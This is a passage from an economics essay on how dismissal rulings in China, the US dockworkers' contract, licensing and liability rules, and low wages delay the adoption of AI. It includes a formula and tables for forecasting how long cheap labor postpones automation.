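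In the best-known case, a technology company in Hangzhou employed a man named Zhou to check the output of language models, at 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When the models took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that an appeals court found the dismissal unlawful. The court reasoned that a "major change" usually means something like a merger or a relocation, that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

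A Beijing arbitration panel had already ruled for a man who collected map data by hand until his company switched to AI. According to the Chinese news report *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (Huanqiu, 2025), the panel limited "major change" to events that a company can neither foresee nor resist, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces it to move. Adopting AI was the company's own decision, so it could not make the worker bear the risk. L&E Global (2026) reports that two courts agreed. China Daily describes a similar 2024 ruling in Guangzhou on a graphic designer who lost his job to AI.

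A Shanghai court reached a different result in a case involving older software. A retail company installed a data system in its stores, abolished an analyst's position in 2017 and offered him a job in store management with the same rank and pay. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The court accepted that the new system was a major change and upheld the dismissal. Shanghai's courts appear to be more lenient than others on this point, but the company had also made a much better offer than Zhou's employer did.

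Even where workers win, the rulings make replacement more expensive without preventing it. The court ordered Zhou's employer to pay him over 260,000 yuan, between ten and eleven months of his former salary, but he did not get his job back. If dismissing a worker costs ten months' wages, and the employer has to recover that sum at 20% a year, as with the price of the hypothetical machine in the first section, the yearly saving in wages falls by a sixth and the machine's break-even wage rises from $10,000 to $12,000. If the award came on top of the 311,695 yuan that the company had originally offered, Zhou's dismissal cost nearly two years' pay, which would raise the break-even wage to about $16,000. An employer who pays $30,000 would buy the machine in either case.

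In October 2026, the Chinese government published guidelines that give priority to AI adoption in industries with labor shortages or dangerous work and call for careful control over its pace in labor-intensive ones, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The guidelines encourage companies to warn workers before deploying AI on a large scale but do not appear to require it. Even without the guidelines, employers would probably use AI first where workers are scarce, because it saves the most there, so this pattern would not show that the guidelines had worked.

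The Chinese government has not turned against AI. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30% of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have negotiated a ban on some uses of AI, which goes further than any Chinese court has. They ratified the contract in February 2025, and it runs until 2030. It covers more than 45,000 workers (Parmar, 2025, *US East and Gulf Coast Dockworkers Ratify New Six-Year Contract*).

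The text, published by the employers' alliance USMX, forbids the use of "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical work. A clerk must watch in real time as each truck enters or leaves. Employers may not build terminals that run without people, and they may not remotely operate ship-to-shore cranes, which load and unload ships. They may use remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard, but they need at least one operator per crane when the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time.

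An employer who wants to introduce other new technology must first agree with the union on how many people will work with it. If they cannot agree, the question goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator. This can take about seven months, not counting the arbitration hearing. An employer who breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If the employer will not admit the violation, the union may refuse to work.

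*U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike* (Wiseman, 2025) reports that the top hourly wage will rise from $39 to $63 over six years. At the higher rate, a dockworker who works 2,000 hours a year would earn $126,000, so forbidden software would have to replace 29 workers to cover the penalty. The raise would normally give employers more reason to automate. But automating a yard crane that still needs an operator saves little labor, so the automated crane has to pay for itself mainly by moving containers faster or stacking them closer together.

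Wages alone don't determine when ports automate. Labor is cheaper in India than in the United States, but Vizhinjam, a new port in southern India, has the remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes that the American contract bans, according to ABB's *Technology sets pace for port transformation in South Asia*. ABB supplies equipment for these cranes. ThePrint reports that no other Indian port had automated yard cranes like Vizhinjam's. Nine of the yard crane operators are women, seven of them from the nearby fishing community, and for most of the nine it is their first job with a regular income.

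Vizhinjam shows that a port can automate even where labor is cheap, though most Indian ports have not followed it. It does not show that the American contract keeps similar cranes out of New York, because Vizhinjam had no existing crane drivers to displace and its owners may have wanted speed and capacity more than savings on labor.

The US West Coast is a better comparison, because dockworkers there are also highly paid but have a contract that favors the employer. The employers' association, PMA, quotes a clause in its *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) that bars the union from interfering with the use of "labor-saving devices." Yet UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found that only three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had any automated cargo handling, which suggests that union contracts are not the main obstacle to automation.

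One reason may be that automated equipment often performs worse than hoped. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that some terminal operators found it slower than conventional equipment, though others could stack containers more densely with it. The study attributes greater automation at selected foreign ports partly to larger cargo volumes and differences in labor availability.

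The Danish shipping group Maersk also had mixed results with automation. Its automated terminal in Rotterdam needed half the labor of its conventional one there, but the semi-automated terminal it opened in Virginia in 2007 did not immediately produce similar returns, according to Fortune (2018). The contract therefore probably does not explain the whole difference between East Coast ports and Rotterdam. The ban on AI in clerical work may have a larger effect, since software that checks containers through a gate is much cheaper than a new crane.

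West Coast dockworkers have also opposed automation despite their contract. SupplyChainBrain reports that a 2022 study for their union concluded that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or some 650, though the union has an interest in a high estimate.

### Licensing and liability

A licensing rule can protect work that no union has organized. In August 2025 Illinois reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals. Companies there may not offer therapy by chatbot, and therapists may not let AI treat clients or make treatment decisions. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they need a client's written consent to use it to record or transcribe a session. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

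Such a law slows automation more when the licensed professional has to do more of the work. If the professional only has to review AI's work, AI may still save most of the labor, but if the professional must do the whole task, AI saves none. Illinois applies this strict rule to therapy but not to the paperwork. If a therapist spends 50 minutes with each client and ten on notes, and AI cuts the notes to two minutes, the therapist can see about 15% more clients in the same time.

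People in Illinois can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot, and some will do so instead of paying a therapist. The law may therefore stop companies from replacing therapists with AI without stopping clients from doing so. The law is meant to protect patients, and keeping therapists in work is inefficient only if a chatbot can treat patients as well and as safely as a person can.

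Liability law lets a firm decide whether to use AI but makes it pay for the AI's mistakes. Suppose software reads a medical scan for $2 but makes one additional serious error per 10,000 scans compared with a doctor. If each error costs the hospital $500,000 in damages, that adds $50 a scan, so the software costs $52 and a doctor who charges $30 is cheaper. In a country where damages are $5,000 and the doctor charges $3, the software costs $2.50 and is cheaper. Low wages and low damages often occur in the same countries, so low damages can partly offset the effect of cheap labor and could even lead hospitals in a poor country to adopt such software first.

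### Public employees and informal firms

Governments often keep workers they could replace, as Vespasian supposedly did. A ministry has no competitor that can take its business by cutting costs, and its employees vote. Public jobs can also support a poor region. Alberto Alesina and colleagues estimated in 2001 that about half of what the Italian state paid its employees in the south was in effect a subsidy.

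A government may also save less than a private employer would. If a clerk costs $3,000 a year and AI could do the work for $1,500, a private firm would save $1,500. A government would save only $200 if it had to give the clerk $1,000 in support and lost $300 in tax. But governments in many poor countries pay clerks more than private firms do, so AI should break even sooner in a ministry than in a local company. A tax office could also use AI to find unpaid taxes, which brings in money without eliminating jobs.

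Informal firms, which have not registered with the state, can usually dismiss workers without consequences. Most Indian workers have informal jobs, so the law on dismissals does not slow automation where they work. But most informal firms are too small to automate much. A street shop handles far fewer invoices than even the small firm in the earlier example. Its owner can use a free chatbot but has little reason to pay for a system that replaces an assistant. If a large competitor automates and takes the shop's customers, the assistant may still lose the job, without severance pay or a court to appeal to.

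Medium-sized firms and large offices are therefore the freest to automate. They have enough work to spread the cost of a system over, and in India they do not need the government's permission to dismiss people.

### Protection for workers or for insiders

Supporters of these brakes argue that a company should not keep all the savings from AI while the workers it replaces bear the losses. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later. Severance pay and advance notice give people money and time to find other work. They also give workers a share of the gains, which might reduce the kind of resistance that kept a profitable cutting die out of Sialkot's soccer-ball factories.

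Opponents reply that the rules protect people who already have good jobs at the expense of everyone else. American dockworkers keep their wages while importers and their customers pay for slower or more expensive ports, and people who want dock jobs gain nothing. Port operators also warn that American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. In India, the rule on dismissals covers factory workers with permanent jobs but not the far larger number in informal work.

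Both arguments are stronger against some rules than others. Severance pay works like a tax on replacing workers, so employers will still replace them where AI saves a great deal. A ban also stops automation that could benefit both employers and workers. If software costing $20,000 a year could do the work of a clerk who earns $120,000, a terminal could pay the clerk $80,000 a year to retire and still save $20,000. The contract forbids this unless the union agrees to change it. But the threat of a ban may give the union the power it needs to get such an offer.

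### Where automation goes instead

Dismissal rules protect current employees, but they don't require a company to replace those who leave. If 15% of a company's clerks leave each year and AI takes over their work, nearly half of the positions will be gone in four years without any dismissals. Young people who would have been hired lose out. This decline would appear in statistics on job postings but not in layoff figures.

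American evidence from before AI supports part of this argument. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied states whose courts had made it easier to sue over unfair dismissal. They found that afterward fewer people moved into and out of jobs, fewer new firms opened, and factories used more capital per worker. Stricter dismissal rules may have encouraged employers to buy machines instead of hiring. But total employment also grew strongly after the change, which the theory does not predict, and the researchers called their findings tentative.

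New firms have an advantage over old ones because they can use AI from the start and have nobody to dismiss. The dockworkers' contract limits this advantage by requiring any new terminal that handles cargo under the contract to use union members. If new technology allows an employer to do the work elsewhere, the employer must still keep it in the port area and give it to union members. Shipping companies could send containers through Canada or Mexico, but for goods bound for New York the extra transport would often cost more than automation saves. The ban could therefore hold until the contract expires in 2030.

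Office work is much easier to move. A Chinese court can penalize a local employer for replacing staff with AI, but it can't penalize an American client for canceling a contract with that employer and using AI instead. The employer may then be able to dismiss the workers lawfully. Fortune (2026) reports that the Hangzhou court distinguished Zhou's case from dismissals caused by "business downsizing or operational difficulties." A company that has just lost its main client could plausibly claim both.

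## Forecasting how long low wages delay automation

The dockworkers' contract expires in 2030, but the delay caused by low wages has no fixed end date. It lasts until automation costs less than local workers. A forecaster can estimate how long that will take from the current gap between the two costs and how fast the cost of automation is falling.

Suppose AI has just reached break-even in a rich country where a worker costs W a year. Its full cost then falls by a share d each year, so after t years the break-even wage is W(1 − d)^t. In a poor country where workers produce as much but cost only W/R, employers reach break-even when

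W(1 − d)^t = W / R, or equivalently t = ln(R) / −ln(1 − d)

Here t is the delay in years between the rich country reaching break-even and the poor country reaching it, assuming the poor country's wage stays fixed.

| Yearly fall in AI's full cost | Wage is 1/5 | Wage is 1/10 | Wage is 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years | 22 years | 28 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |

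The length of the delay depends much more on how fast AI's cost falls than on the size of the wage gap. Doubling the gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds only the time it takes AI's cost to halve, which is 6.6 years if the cost falls 10% a year and one year if it falls 50% a year.

R should be the ratio of the two countries' unit labor costs, not their wages. If workers in the poor country earn a twentieth as much as workers in the rich country but produce half as much, R is 10 instead of 20. If the price of automation falls 10% a year, the delay is then 22 years instead of 28.

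### How fast AI and robots are getting cheaper

Computing costs are falling fast enough to make the delay very short. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost for AI to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year from April 2024 to November 2025. At that rate, a country where wages are a twentieth of those in rich countries would automate less than two years after them.

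Costs fell more slowly for easier work. On the science test, the cost of matching the weakest group of models fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year, compared with 31 for the strongest group. A twentyfold wage gap would delay automation by 5.6 years at the slower rate and by less than a year at the faster one. The cost of running the newest and best models, however, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. A job that only the newest models can do may therefore be too expensive to automate at first, even in a rich country.

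More recent data give similar results. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked prices on the marketplace OpenRouter until October 2026. The price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year. At that rate, a twentyfold gap would mean a delay of 2.4 years. But the average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year, because they kept switching to more capable models. At 17%, the delay would be 16 years. The faster rate is the better guide for a task such as entering invoices, where a firm needs only a certain level of accuracy.

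A firm gets these savings only if it switches models, since developers seldom cut the price of an existing one. It may have to switch anyway, because Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop offering a version after 16 months. The firm must test its system again after each switch, and the cost of testing does not fall with the price of tokens.

List prices have fallen more slowly than the cost of a given level of quality. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the price of input tokens fell 60-fold between 2020 and 2026, roughly halving every year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no steady fall for the most expensive. Neither measure fully accounts for improvements in the models. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, today's budget models match the best models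 of three months earlier on most tests of professional and agent work.

The rate at which AI costs fall is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that cheaper hardware cuts them by a factor of about 1.3 a year and more efficient software by 3.2, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for software. If the hardware figure is right, that interval implies that a twentyfold gap delays automation by 1.4 to 4.3 years. The decline could slow, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, because very small models may never handle general agent work well. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to be less reliable elsewhere than their benchmark scores suggest.

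Robots are getting cheaper much more slowly. In 2018, VOA Learning English reported that their cost was falling by about 6% a year. At that rate, a twentyfold wage gap would delay robots by 48 years. Prices may have fallen faster since then, but even at 20% a year the delay would be more than 13 years.

### Which assumptions matter most

The delay depends mostly on the part of an AI system's cost that falls slowest. Suppose that when a rich-country employer breaks even, computing makes up 90% of the cost and gets 71% cheaper each year, while integration and equipment make up the other 10% and get 10% cheaper each year. An employer paying one-twentieth of the rich-country wage would break even 6.6 years later, compared with 2.4 years if the whole cost fell as fast as computing. If integration and equipment made up half the cost at the start, the delay would be 22 years.

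If they never get cheaper and make up more than 5% of the original cost, the poor country never breaks even. In the invoice example, tokens accounted for only two of the 17 cents that AI cost before checking, so a forecaster who applied the fall in token prices to the whole bill would greatly underestimate the delay. Local programmers' work is an exception because it already costs less where wages are low.

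Local wages may also change. If they grow by a share g each year, the delay becomes

t = ln(R) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 − d)]

With a twentyfold gap and AI costs falling by 10% a year, wage growth of 5% a year shortens the delay from 28 years to 19, while a 5% yearly fall in wages lengthens it to 55. If AI costs fall by 50% a year, the delay stays between 4.0 and 4.7 years under the same changes in wages. Accurate wage forecasts are therefore important for predicting when employers will adopt robots, but almost unnecessary for software. Wages should be measured in the currency in which employers pay for AI, so a devaluation has the same effect as a pay cut.

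Wages could rise or fall. Banga and te Velde (2018), in *Digitalisation and the future of African manufacturing*, expected rising wages to make automation more attractive even in low-income countries. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which workers who lose their jobs compete for the remaining ones and push wages down. Automation would then save employers less, so the delay would lengthen, but only because workers had become poorer.

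### How published forecasts treat wages

Banga and te Velde forecast that robots would become cheaper than workers in furniture making in 2023 in the United States and in 2034 in Kenya, a delay of 11 years. If robot costs fall by 6% a year and wages stay fixed, 11 years is only long enough to close a twofold gap in labor costs, so the forecast must also depend on something else, such as rising Kenyan wages or lower costs for running a robot in Kenya.

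Most of the recent AI forecasts leave out wages. The World Bank projected AI exposure and AI use separately for the ten years to 2035. In its moderate scenario for exposure, 2.5% of the occupations that AI cannot yet affect become exposed each year, and a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed by 2035. In its advanced scenario, AI also becomes able to do routine manual work, so the rate is 10% a year and more than half of jobs are exposed.

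The World Bank projected AI adoption from the share of people who used ChatGPT in 2025. In its baseline scenario, adoption follows a curve like the internet's, reaching 95% of people in rich countries and 75% in poorer ones by 2055. Use in the poorer countries rises more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with rich countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. In a more optimistic scenario, both groups reach 95% by 2055, and use in the poorer countries rises nearly twentyfold in the first decade.

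The World Bank concludes that the pace of adoption matters more than technical progress, since adoption could rise twentyfold while faster progress would raise exposure only about fourfold. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because adoption starts close to zero and too many jobs are already exposed for exposure to rise twentyfold. The adoption curves also describe the use of a free chatbot, not when employers will replace workers.

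The World Bank's growth estimates are instead based on current adoption. They apply findings from several studies of AI's effect on productivity to other countries, adjusting for each country's adoption rate and exposure to AI. In the most optimistic case, AI raises growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. By one method, lower adoption in developing countries accounts for two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains. The estimates for developing countries would soon be too low if adoption there rose as fast as the World Bank's own ten-year scenarios suggest.

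The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) assumes the opposite, that rich and poor countries get the same productivity gains. Depending on the scenario, AI adds 0.6 or 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, or raises it to 2.7% worldwide. It describes equal gains as "especially optimistic" for developing economies and leaves out how adoption spreads. In effect, these scenarios assume no delay in poor countries, whereas the growth estimates keep them as far behind rich countries as they are now.

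*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which wages respond to AI. About half of workers in the model have informal jobs, and only formal firms use AI, which they import. The researchers simulated a 1% fall in the world price of AI. If AI mainly replaces formal workers, demand for them weakens and more people turn to informal work. If AI mainly makes them more productive, formal employment and wages rise.

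The model gives forecasters a reason not to treat wages as fixed. AI could delay the next round of automation if it replaces formal workers and so adds to the supply of cheap labor, or bring that round forward if it makes those workers more productive and raises wages. The model cannot be used to predict which will happen, because how easily AI replaces workers is an assumption in each case.

Low-paid workers also do relatively well, but for a different reason, in a projection for the United States by Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025). In *Technology and Labor Markets*, they compared patents with job descriptions since the nineteenth century and found that twentieth-century technology had raised demand for better-paid, more educated occupations. They expect AI to partly reverse this because they assume it will automate mental tasks that need little experience.

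The projection is based on which tasks AI can do, not on whether replacing low-paid workers would save money, so it offers no evidence that low wages delay automation. In it, cleaners' jobs are safe because AI cannot clean, and they would be just as safe at three times the pay. The projection also depends on AI remaining much better at mental than at manual work, which the World Bank's advanced scenario does not assume.

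### Whether cheap labor buys time

Banga and te Velde concluded that African countries "have longer to prepare" for automation. Brookings' *What do automation and artificial intelligence mean for Africa?* similarly argued that industries with few robots, such as clothing and footwear, would stay open to low-wage countries. Between 2003–07 and 2011–15, the number of new foreign investment projects in clothing and leather fell in China and several Eastern European countries but rose in Ethiopia, Indonesia, Serbia and Vietnam.

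The best argument for this view is that low wages delay AI that replaces workers much more than AI that helps them. The World Bank (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries, but that the share of jobs at risk of automation is less than a third of the share in rich countries. A clinic could give its nurses a free chatbot years before replacing any of them would save money. Employers also lose nothing by waiting while workers cost less than AI, and by the time they buy it, firms in rich countries will have found many of its faults.

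A delay in automation helps countries only if they use the time to prepare. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's study, said countries have little time to get this right.

On the pessimistic view, poor countries will lose export work while missing out on AI's productivity gains. The blog Under Development argues that every country with sustained rapid growth since 1950 achieved it through exports, which low wages made competitive. Office work that is easy to send abroad is also easy to automate, because it is digital and the client can check the results. Cheap labor may therefore protect these jobs least, although employment in Indian and Philippine outsourcing is still growing.

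The delay formula supports this argument. In the earlier example of the American bank, AI has to cost less than the $12 an hour that the Philippine call center charges, not the agent's $4 wage. An American employee costs $30 an hour, so R is 2.5, not 7.5. If the full cost of AI, including checking, halves every year, the bank will replace the call center just 1.3 years after replacing American staff becomes profitable.

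ODI, the research institute that published Banga and te Velde's study, calculated that robots in the United States would be cheaper than Kenyan furniture workers by 2033, a year before robots in Kenya would be. Kenya could then lose an export industry to automation abroad before Kenyan employers had reason to automate.

Workers who keep their export jobs may still lose income, because clients will not pay them more than AI would cost. Under Development reports that posted hourly rates for translation on the freelance site Upwork fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT appeared. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the most these workers can charge will keep falling. A forecaster who counted only jobs would miss that cheap labor was holding off automation because workers were accepting less and less pay.

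Losing a few well-paid export jobs could matter a lot. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. A World Bank model of Poland suggests that a country that adopts AI late never recovers the gains it missed.

The argument about missed gains is weaker for firms that serve local customers. If a shop's clerks cost less than the software that could replace them, buying the software would lower the shop's profits. The larger risk is that such firms will lack the digital records they need to use AI when it becomes cheap enough.

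The two conclusions are mostly about different workers, so both could be right in the same country. Cheap labor probably delays automation for shop assistants and for most garment workers, because the machines that could replace them are still expensive. The delay is much shorter for call-center agents and programmers with foreign clients. Even in clothing, cheap labor may not create many new jobs. Under Development notes that Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while employment in the industry stayed flat, though higher prices or more expensive garments could explain part of the increase in exports.

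### Mistakes in applying the historical analogy

Rome lacked the technology to automate, so its history doesn't prove that cheap labor can hold back machines for centuries. Hero's steam-driven sphere, for example, would have been unprofitable at any wage. AI systems that already do a job profitably in rich countries are more like the tomato harvester, which worked before most growers had a reason to buy it.

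Even a good historical case does not show how long the delay will be this time, because costs may fall at a different rate. If a machine took a century to become profitable at a twentieth of the wage at which it was first profitable, its cost fell by only about 3% a year. The cost of computing is falling many times faster, although the cost of fitting it into a firm may not be. The history supports using the formula, but the forecaster still needs a current estimate of d, the annual rate at which the cost falls.

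Adoption can be fast once it begins, even after a long delay. A forecaster who extended the early-1960s trend for California's tomato harvester would have missed almost all of its spread.

Treating AI exposure as adoption leads to the opposite mistake, because a worker can be fully exposed to a system that costs more than the worker does. Even after wages pass the break-even level, AI may go unused, as the cutting dies did in Sialkot. The formula gives the date when AI starts to save money, but institutions or missing inputs can delay its use well beyond that date.

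Forecasters can also easily count the same delay twice. If low wages have already slowed AI adoption in poor countries, a growth curve fitted to those countries' current adoption rates includes that effect. Adding the formula's delay to the curve would make predicted adoption too slow.

Tracking only the price of AI can also mislead forecasters. Garg and colleagues found rule-based software to be very important in low-income countries, but much of that software has existed for decades, so cheaper language models may do little to speed up its adoption.

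A country's average wage doesn't show which workers AI will affect first. Where the average wage is a twentieth of the rich-country level, an accountant may earn four times the average, which makes R 5 instead of 20. If AI's cost halves every year, automating the accountant's work will become worthwhile two years before automating similar work done at the average wage.
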